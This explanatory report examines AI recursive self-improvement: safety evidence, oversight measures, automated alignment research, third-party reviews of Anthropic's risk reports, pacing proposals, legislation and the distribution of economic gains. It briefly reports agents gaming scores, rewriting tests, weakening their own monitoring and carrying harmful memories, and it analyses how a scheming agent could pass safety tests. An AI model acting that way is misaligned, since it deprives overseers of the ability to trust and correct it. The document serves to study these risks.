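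Anthropic's staff chose how to train Mythos 5.2 and whether to release it. AIDE² is closer to unsupervised improvement. Its agents gamed their scores less often as it rewrote them, although nobody had selected for that. Drift is not inevitable even when the evaluator measures only performance, but developers have no good reason to rely on getting the same result.

### Short tests and long runs

Most of the evidence comes from short runs. SAHOO ran for at most about 20 cycles and ReSI for at most three accepted rounds. The leading self-improvement studies that Pu and colleagues compare range from two training cycles to 100 rounds of search. A system that updated itself every day would pass 100 updates in just over three months.

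A short run without a failure provides little reassurance. If each update carries the same independent risk, 20 safe updates in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure risk above about 14% per update. To show that the risk was below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 safe updates in a row. A 50-round test of the service agent would have ended before its safety collapsed.

Short experiments can also exaggerate the danger. Mao and colleagues made half of the learning tasks malicious, and Shao and colleagues wrote many of the misleading memories themselves. Such tests are a good way to find out how a failure can happen, but they can't show how often it would happen over years of ordinary use.

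Gong and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers would give two identical copies of a system the same tasks but let only one update itself. Testing both with the same outside evaluator would separate the effects of the updates from those of the tasks. The researchers could then remove whatever first caused a failure, let the system keep updating, and see whether the failure came back.

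## Can people oversee the process and stop it?

A company that lets an AI system modify itself has to decide which changes to allow before the results of long-run safety tests arrive. It can restrict what the system may change, test each change, have people approve it, release it in stages, restore an earlier version, or halt the process. All of these measures have gaps, and checking can take more resources than the work the system does.

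### Limits on change and protected evaluators

The simplest restriction is to prevent the system from changing some of its own parts. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, could rewrite their own code but not the rules for choosing parents. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2*, the procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. Keeping this procedure fixed prevents bad edits to it, which would affect every later choice. It does not prevent harm in the parts that stay editable, such as a saved skill that leaks files, and it prevents useful improvements to the fixed parts.

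The restriction has to be enforceable from outside the system, for example through file permissions on a separate machine. If the system can edit the file that lists its limits, it can remove them.

A protected evaluator catches changes that lower the system's score and stops the system from raising its score by rewriting the test, but it misses anything the test doesn't measure. Of the 45 self-improving systems in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, 69% use a target that a program can check, such as a set of software tests or an answer key, though few safety properties can be checked this way.

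A survey of self-improving robots, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), therefore separates the checks inside the loop, which decide which changes to keep, from an independent evaluation of the results. A change can pass the checks without making the robot any better. The survey also describes KnowBody, a system that stops using a learned rule when the robot revises the estimate of its own body that the rule depends on. The rule returns only after passing a new check. Developers of language-model agents could likewise treat a passed safety test as out of date once the agent changes a part that the test relied on.

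### The cost of checking

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured self-improvement's use of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. They ran six methods with two language models on 105 software tasks and 89 command-line tasks. Three of the methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, search for better scaffolds or skills and test the candidates on earlier tasks. All three used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks themselves, with both models and on both sets of tasks.

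Verification accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the tokens these methods used for improvement. In one run, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-test skills it already had and 182 million to do the 89 tasks.

A much simpler method kept one short note, revised it after failures, and adopted each revision without testing it. It was at least as accurate as the three more complex methods in every comparison, and it used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Some of the differences in accuracy were tiny, and one was a single task out of 105.

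The result gives companies a commercial reason to skip verification, but the tests checked only whether an agent solved its tasks, so safety tests would cost extra. An untested note is also the sort of memory that carried harm between tasks in the experiments by Mao and colleagues. A company with a limited budget could focus its safety checks on changes that affect many later decisions, such as an edit to the selection rule, and check a note about one codebase more lightly.

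### Human approval

A person reviewing a change can notice a problem the tests weren't designed to catch, and can reject the change because its purpose is wrong. Human review works best for readable edits to a scaffold, and adds little to the tests when the change is to a model's weights.

Oversight also gets harder as the number of proposed changes grows. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a week, ten of them harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. One harmful change gets through each week. If the number of proposals rises eightfold and the reviewers stay just as accurate, eight get through. But the same staff would have only an eighth of the time for each proposal, so their accuracy would probably fall.

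In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) doubts that human approval would remain meaningful. He compares it to a judge's bail decision after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people would find it much harder to reject a superhuman system's argument about an even more capable successor. Reviewers can demand more than a label, such as experiments they can repeat, but that helps only while they can understand the experiments and have time to run them.

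Companies may also come to see reviewers as a delay. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. They described a possible final phase of automation in which results improve when people stop overseeing the work. The pessimists among them expected companies to then remove people from the process entirely.

### Release, rollback and halting

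In a staged release, a company tries a new version on a few users before giving it to everyone. This limits the damage from faults that appear only in real use. Before the first stage, the company still needs to know roughly what the model can do, and tests increasingly fail to show this. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

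METR (2026) relied more heavily on Anthropic when it assessed Mythos 5.1. Its main evidence included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

A check on recursive self-improvement can also come too late if it happens at public release, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Of the 20 people who gave Field a clear view, only four expected companies to make their models capable of AI research available to the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before *internal* deployment, which comes early enough to matter for the next generation.

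Rollback restores an earlier version of the code or weights. It works well when someone notices a bad update quickly, but it can't recover leaked files, undo a cyberattack, or fix other models that have already trained on the faulty version's output.

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more improvements a rollback can undo. If a system updates every day and people discover a fault after 30 days, going back to a safe version could erase a month of improvements. They could instead look for the faulty update by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the range, which takes about five tests. That works only if one update caused the fault and the test detects it reliably.

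Stopping a system can limit harm that the other measures failed to prevent, provided that somebody notices in time and the stop reaches every copy. Most current models obey a shutdown request that they can verify, but a company should also be able to cut off an agent's computing power and revoke its passwords without its cooperation. Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so a lack of alarms does not prove that nothing is wrong. Monitoring can also fail when no agent has interfered with it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, describes a gap in one of the company's safety classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months.

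### Could AI do the alignment work?

If AI speeds up work on capabilities but not on safety, safety research will fall further behind. Many people at AI companies therefore want AI systems to do alignment research too, and there is some evidence that these systems can. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked alone on ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, it searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. It found fixes for all ten that improved the relevant benchmarks without making the models less capable.

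The accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the limits of this result. The researchers checked capabilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and did not test whether the fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A self-modifying system changes repeatedly, so a fix would be of little use if the next round of training removed it.

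All ten failures were ones that people had already identified and learned to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the rest of the work is much less suitable for automation. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and examine a plan in three steps:

1. People build AI agents that can do alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning that they are not secretly pursuing a hidden objective.
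2. The agents help to assess the safety of each new generation, and take over more of the research as they improve.
3. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over the main responsibility for the research.

The plan can fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus, but their judgement on others is systematically wrong, and agents trained on it will learn to make the same errors.

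Deciding what an experiment implies about a future system is difficult. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers study substitutes such as honesty tests and weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can learn about the real system from these substitutes.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming, and that a scheming agent passes each of ten tests half the time and a safe agent always passes. The table shows the remaining chance that the agent is scheming if it passes all ten.

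| How the tests are related | Remaining chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| Each test fails or succeeds independently | 0.02% |
| There is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that lets a scheming agent pass every test | 2.5% |
| All ten tests rest on one assumption and always give the same result | 11% |

Even an unlikely shared flaw raises the risk a hundredfold. If copies of one model did all ten studies, they would share weights and training, so a flaw common to all ten studies would be more likely than if ten separate human teams had done them.

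Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones for other reasons too. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are those people tend to miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later, agents may offer arguments that no person can follow, or invent their own measures of alignment, and any flaws in those measures would spread to all the research that used the measures.

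Most sciences eventually correct such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory changed their minds. An AI company may not get the chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment, because it might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

There are two main ideas for training agents to do the difficult tasks well. One is to train them on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of past honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But people can't tell whether it has without judging the difficult tasks. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably, for instance by having two AI systems debate each other. But existing methods don't recombine the answers well when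 the errors in them are related, as they are in the table.

This is a strong argument against letting AI systems make the final judgement about safety, but a weaker one against using them for experiments. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often serious errors get past reviewers. They suggest a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Human researchers also make errors that go undetected, and without AI they may not finish in time to affect the next model.

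Conitzer goes further and calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. Once people stop contributing, the first automated researcher and whatever it builds are either aligned with humanity or not, so creating that researcher is "the last bit of alignment work we do". He allows a possible exception if the AI could simulate people so faithfully that their views still counted, but nobody can currently do that.

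The argument depends on people giving up all further involvement. If the automated researcher were corrigible, people could hand over the work and still intervene when they found a mistake. But they would still have to notice the mistake, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to become difficult. Conitzer thinks some automated alignment work would be better than none if companies start recursive self-improvement anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

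### Anthropic's warning threshold

As of 2026, Anthropic uses some of these measures. Its safety policy includes a threshold for the automation of AI research, meant to give early warning of dramatically faster progress. The company publishes risk reports on where its models stand, and METR has reviewed them.

In February, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR agreed with the rating in May because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it. The review caught weaknesses that the company had missed, though at a time when both judged the risk to be very low.

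The August report rated the risk as low. By then, according to the security blogger, models scored too near the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to reveal much. Estimates of how much AI sped up the company's research therefore mattered more. Brinsa reports that the private version of the report stated less confidently than the public one that the speedup was below a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was "plausible".

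In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger is great. But no available method can distinguish a speedup of 1.97 from one of 2, so a company can claim for months to be below such a threshold by choosing the more convenient estimate. A better rule would require extra precautions unless the company could show that it was clearly below the threshold, so that uncertainty led to more caution.

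The warning also came late. METR's review appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, the last date the August report covered, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### What redaction did to outside scrutiny

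METR's most in-depth review of Anthropic produced the least public evidence. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic did not use its power to veto or redact the review, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report.

For the November assessment, METR had access to Anthropic's researchers, its internal training metrics and test scores from its unreleased models. Brinsa writes that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask to test the unreleased models. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. METR could tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted material, but could not always describe that material clearly, because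 doing so might have revealed sensitive information.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report. White said the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard to verify.

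The concern about other developers is reasonable, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make everyone's systems harder to oversee. But it is a stronger reason to withhold the details from the public than from officials or a second evaluator bound to secrecy. A second evaluator could check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly without revealing it to competitors, but the company under review currently decides who can check METR's work.

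### Proposals to limit the pace

All of these checks would be easier if AI improved more slowly. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

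*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. White's letter describes one of them as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that would keep people in the loop. Such a limit needs a measure of speed, and companies disagree about what to measure.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

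Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but raised several objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates the first objection, since its coding score more than doubled while the model's weights, and therefore its perplexity, stayed the same. The objection about reinforcement learning is also serious, because such training can teach models to seek reward. A limit based on perplexity alone might slow training on text prediction while encouraging training that is worse for safety. Adding tests of practical work and a measure of research speed would leave fewer gaps, though none of these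 measures is precise.

Even people who favour strict conditions struggle to agree on them. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions that would have to be met before anyone went ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI. He thinks the members had very different outcomes in mind, from a more powerful version of present AI to a system whose reasoning people could not follow at all. Field's interviewees also disagreed about which thresholds should trigger government action. A precise threshold is easier to enforce but less suited to an uncertain danger.

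### Legislation

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in how directly they would affect self-improvement:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards.
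- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Approval before release would catch some dangerous products but could miss a model that a company uses only for its own research. Evaluators inside the company could see such a model, which makes the SAFE AI Act the best suited of the three to recursive self-improvement. However, most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. That is probably after the date when the AI Futures Project expects a company to do better with only AI researchers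 than with only human ones.

Congress is unlikely to move that quickly. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

An American law would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Field therefore recommends funding research on how countries could verify an agreement, such as a promise to stop a training run. He believes verification is possible, but the equipment and methods do not yet exist on the necessary scale.

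## Who would capture the economic gains?

Even if a self-modifying system stayed safe and its improvements reached the wider economy, the gains would not automatically spread evenly. Workers could receive them as wages, and owners of capital as profits and rent. AI developers and their suppliers could keep a large part. Users could gain by getting more value from a product than they pay for it. The evidence so far comes from AI that does part of people's work, and there are only economic models of AI that does all of it.

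### When AI raises wages and when it lowers them

AI that does part of a job can make the rest of the job more valuable, but if it does the whole job, the worker has to compete with its price. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how plentiful machines are.

Suppose making a product takes many tasks that each receive an equal share of spending, and there are five machines per worker. Each machine is as good as a person at the tasks it can do. If the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 40% to 70%, output rises by 52% but wages fall by 24%. With 20 machines per worker, the same change raises wages by 15%, because output grows much more when the machines taking on tasks are so plentiful.

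The standard model of production does not distinguish between individual tasks. In this model, as capital (machines, buildings, chips and software) accumulates, the way income is split between capital and labor depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, written σ. When capital per worker rises by some factor, the ratio of capital's share of income to labor's share is multiplied by that factor raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ.

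Suppose capital receives 40% of income and labor 60%, a ratio of 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.5, the ratio rises to 1.44 and capital's share to 59%. If the elasticity is 0.7, the ratio falls to 0.25 and capital's share to 20%.

| After a tenfold rise in capital per worker | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
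| Capital's share of income | 59% | 20% |
| Output per worker | 3.1 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
| Wages | 2.1 times as high | 2.6 times as high |
| Total income from capital | 4.6 times as high | 2% lower |

Wages at least double in both cases, so a falling labor share doesn't have to mean falling wages. In the second case, owners have ten times as much capital but earn slightly less from it. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare these owners to people who own the oases in a desert. If they all dig new oases, the price of water falls so far that their combined income drops.

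Most evidence suggests that the elasticity has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. But the standard model only covers adding more capital of the same kind. AI also changes what capital can do, and that change lowered wages in the example with five machines.

### Workers who build AI and workers who compete with it

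People make AI, and *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) shows how this affects wages. It classifies workers by role instead of skill. Some workers, such as translators and routine programmers, do tasks that AI can also do. As long as firms use both these workers and AI, the workers can earn only what the equivalent AI costs, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper.

The engineers and researchers who build AI do best. Their wages grow faster than the economy because AI companies and other employers compete to hire them. Nurses, managers and others who neither build AI nor are replaced by it see their wages grow at the same rate as the economy.

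Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls the supply of AI. The company makes less AI than competing companies would and charges more for it. The table shows results from a simplified version of their model, without the nurses and managers, when AI is four times as productive as when firms first adopted it. The two remaining groups are the same size and matter equally to production.

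| Change since firms first adopted AI | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | +25% | +19% |
| Wages of workers who compete with AI | −50% | −31% |
| Wages of workers who build AI | +100% | +44% |
| Monopoly profit, as a share of output | none | 10% |

A monopoly therefore protects some workers from AI but makes the economy smaller. At this stage, its profit is less than the income lost by workers who compete with AI. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, profit exceeds those losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when it was first adopted, so before then a tax on profit alone could not fully cover them.

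While firms are still replacing workers with AI, retraining does not narrow the wage gap between workers AI can replace and workers who build it. That gap depends on how productive AI is and how companies make it, not on how many people are in each group. A translator who becomes an AI engineer earns more, but the gap between translators and engineers stays the same.

The model assumes that AI cannot replace the people who build it, although self-improving AI would replace them. In one extension, AI does some of the work of making AI but still can't replace the best-paid builders. If it could, they would have to compete with AI too, and more of the gains would go to the owners of scarce inputs such as chips, energy and data. The main version of the model has no capital owners, so it can't show how large their share would be.

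### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest warning in current employment data is for workers at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of Americans and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

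Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses. Companies mainly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and base pay changed much less than employment did. Jackson and Kanik assume that everyone keeps working and only wages adjust, so their model would not capture this effect.

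The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI. It is larger in their data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

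Surveys of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia are more reassuring. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) cites work by Yotzov and colleagues in which most firms reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity. But a firm that hires two fewer graduates might well report no effect, so the surveys are weak evidence against a problem limited to young workers.

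### Whether developers keep the profit

AI developers can bring in large revenues without making a profit. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million, spending about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue. The company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. Quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the previous quarter.

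Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge related to its financing. Its spending commitments are a better guide to who gets the money. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), the company has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion due within 12 months. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion, less than the payments due in those 12 months.

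Much of what customers pay Anthropic therefore goes to its suppliers. In an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, Patel notes that an H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although better chips are now available. Smarter models make each chip more useful, and whoever owns the chips can charge for part of that benefit.

Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that the way companies improve AI naturally concentrates the industry. Larger models need more chips, data and money, so the companies that already have these can pull further ahead. Anthropic's accounts fit this argument better for computing suppliers than for model developers, because a developer that could charge whatever it liked would not need to run at a loss unless it was deliberately spending ahead of demand.

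Competition also limits what developers can charge. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen3.5 and run it on rented chips, so its price should stay close to the cost of computing. Suppose a business gains $20 each time a model completes a task correctly, and an open model succeeds 80% of the time while a proprietary one succeeds 90%. The proprietary model is worth only $2 more per task, so the business won't pay a larger premium, however much the developer spent on training.

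Self-improvement could increase that premium if it let one developer improve its systems faster than rivals could copy them. If rivals caught up within months, most of the gain would reach customers through lower prices. Early investors could still make fortunes in the meantime by selling their shares to people who expected later profits.

Innovators usually seem to have kept very little of the value they created. William Nordhaus estimated that they captured only about 3% of the total benefit from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. AI might be an exception if only a few companies could afford to develop it.

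### What users gain

Users benefit when a product is worth more to them than it costs, and economists call the difference consumer surplus. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From 1,908 answers in March 2026, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50 to do so. Multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025.

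The median user would give up AI for only about $11. If everyone valued AI that little, the total would be $16 billion, so a minority of keen users accounts for most of the benefit. The true average may be higher, because 12% of people refused even $500, or lower, because nobody actually had to give up AI and people don't always do what they say they would.

The researchers conclude that consumers capture most of the gains, since the $172 billion surplus is about 12 times the $14.2 billion they give for revenue. But the revenue figure is a July 2025 forecast of worldwide consumer spending that year, and it excludes sales to businesses. Counting business sales, Anthropic alone now takes in more than $14.2 billion every quarter. The surplus may still be larger than revenue, but this comparison greatly exaggerates the difference.

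Users will keep the surplus only if prices stay low. Three-quarters of the people surveyed had no paid subscription. If competition weakened, developers could charge these users and turn part of the surplus into profit.

### Gains by country

In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Fan and Nguyen tried to measure how AI's benefits differ between countries. They used samples of about a million Claude conversations each, matched every conversation to a job task, and multiplied the time saved by local wages. For example, modifying existing software takes an estimated 3.5 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it.

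Fan and Nguyen estimate that the labor cost of the time saved by using AI totals $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the combined GDP of 86 countries. Under other assumptions about how much people use AI, the total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The time savings are themselves model-based estimates, and the total does not measure extra output. Fan and Nguyen leave open whether workers or their employers receive the benefit.

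One concentration index compares how much different occupations use AI with how many people work in them. It is zero when the benefits favour neither well-paid nor badly paid jobs, and close to 1 when nearly all of them go to the best-paid. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Fewer than 5% of Tanzanian workers have professional jobs, so almost everyone else there gains little directly from using AI.

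Between November 2025 and February 2026, concentration fell in 53 of 110 countries, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It was more likely to fall where English is an official language, perhaps because models learn more from English text about local institutions. But the sample excludes China and covers only Claude, whose users have been more likely than those of other chatbots to be software engineers. Some of the apparent spread may come from Claude attracting new kinds of users.

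### If AI could do all work

No current data can show what would happen to wages if machines could do everything people do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models such an economy, assuming that computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

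In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People can still work, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. If a computer can do an hour's worth of accounting for $30, an accountant can earn at most $30 an hour. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, but the same limit applies to its pay.

Wages don't fall to zero, because using a computer for one job means not using it for another. Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AI could do all work. Wages then stop growing while output keeps growing as fast as computing power, so labor's share of income approaches zero.

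The average does not show individual losses. Suppose machines already do part of every job, and better algorithms halve the computing they need in every job. Each unit of computing becomes twice as valuable and wages stay the same. If the algorithms instead improve only at accounting, accountants' wages fall.

By Restrepo's figures, labor's share might take decades to collapse. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all those computers. If total computing doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to catch up, at which point labor's share in his model could be at most half. The collapse could come sooner if AI needed much less computing than a brain to do the same work.

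Trammell and Patel also expect labor's share of income to approach zero, and ask who would own the capital. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Many others have most of their wealth in a house, which would be of little use to an automated economy.

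The gap could then keep growing, because wages would no longer help poorer families catch up, while rich people save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to most people. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If two equal fortunes grew at 10% and 7% a year, the first would be about four times as large as the second after 50 years.

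In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes the claim that labor's share of income would fall to zero. He argues that even if capital easily replaced labor, people would stop adding capital once the return was too low to cover depreciation and make saving worthwhile. Capital's share might then settle at 50% to 70%.

The earlier production model illustrates his point. Suppose capital initially earns 15% a year before depreciation, and people stop accumulating it when the return falls to 9%, enough to cover 5% depreciation and pay savers 4%. With an elasticity of 1.5, they stop once capital per worker has roughly quadrupled, and capital's share settles at 52%. If AI raised depreciation to 8% by making machines obsolete faster, capital's share would reach only 45%.

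This calculation holds technology fixed, which favours Albrecht. Trammell and Patel expect robots to build more robots without human help, which could keep returns far above 5%. They disagree with Albrecht partly about whether something else, such as land or energy, would then become scarce enough to lower returns. Nobody can settle that from past estimates of the elasticity, because people have been essential to production throughout the period those estimates cover.

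Labor could also keep a large share if people wanted some services to come from other people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson argues that human-made work and human connection will keep their value. Imas describes an experiment in which people offered much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by AI. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the person's print, but their offers for the AI print did not change. The preference may apply mainly to work that feels personal.

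Trammell replies that machines will also give people new things to buy. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, yogurt and yurts, people would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Trammell expects the same with AI but accepts that the outcome is uncertain. Imas says economists lack data on what people would pay for human involvement.

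The blogger thezvi points out in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel also assume a world that still supports human life. That is a large assumption about a time when AI systems could do everything people do, and safety research would have to justify it.

Full automation could also stop poor countries from catching up with rich ones. Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest by giving their workers better equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel credit Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with pointing out in 2021 that this source of growth would disappear once capital could easily replace labor. A country's relative income would then depend mainly on how much capital it already had. Countries rich in oil or minerals might do better, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in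 developing countries.

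## Does the prospect of unequal gains make the process more dangerous?

The first company to reach self-sustaining acceleration might keep much of the profit, while an accident could harm everyone. Each company therefore has a reason to take risks that would be foolish if it had to bear all of the harm itself, and each may also fear what would happen if a rival got there first.

### Conitzer's game

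Conitzer models the choice as a game between two developers, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains 1, and each process started does expected damage of *r* to each developer. The table gives the payoffs for three values of *r*.

| Damage from each process (*r*) | Both start | Only one starts: payoff to that developer | Only one starts: payoff to the other | Neither starts |
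|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 each | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3/4 | −0.5 each | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3/2 | −2 each | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When *r* is 1/4, both developers start and both benefit. When it is 3/4, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, so both start and end up with −0.5, when they would have had 0 if neither had started. When it is 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a developer with no rival.

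Starting always changes a developer's own payoff by 1 − *r*, so a self-interested developer starts whenever *r* is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is negative when *r* is above 1/2. Because each developer ignores the damage it does to the other, the dilemma arises whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1.

In this version, a developer loses nothing when its rival succeeds, apart from the damage. Suppose instead that the gain of 1 comes entirely from customers taken from the other developer. If both start, the gains cancel and each gets −2*r*. Both are then worse off than if neither had started, at any level of risk, but each still has a reason to start whenever *r* is below 1.

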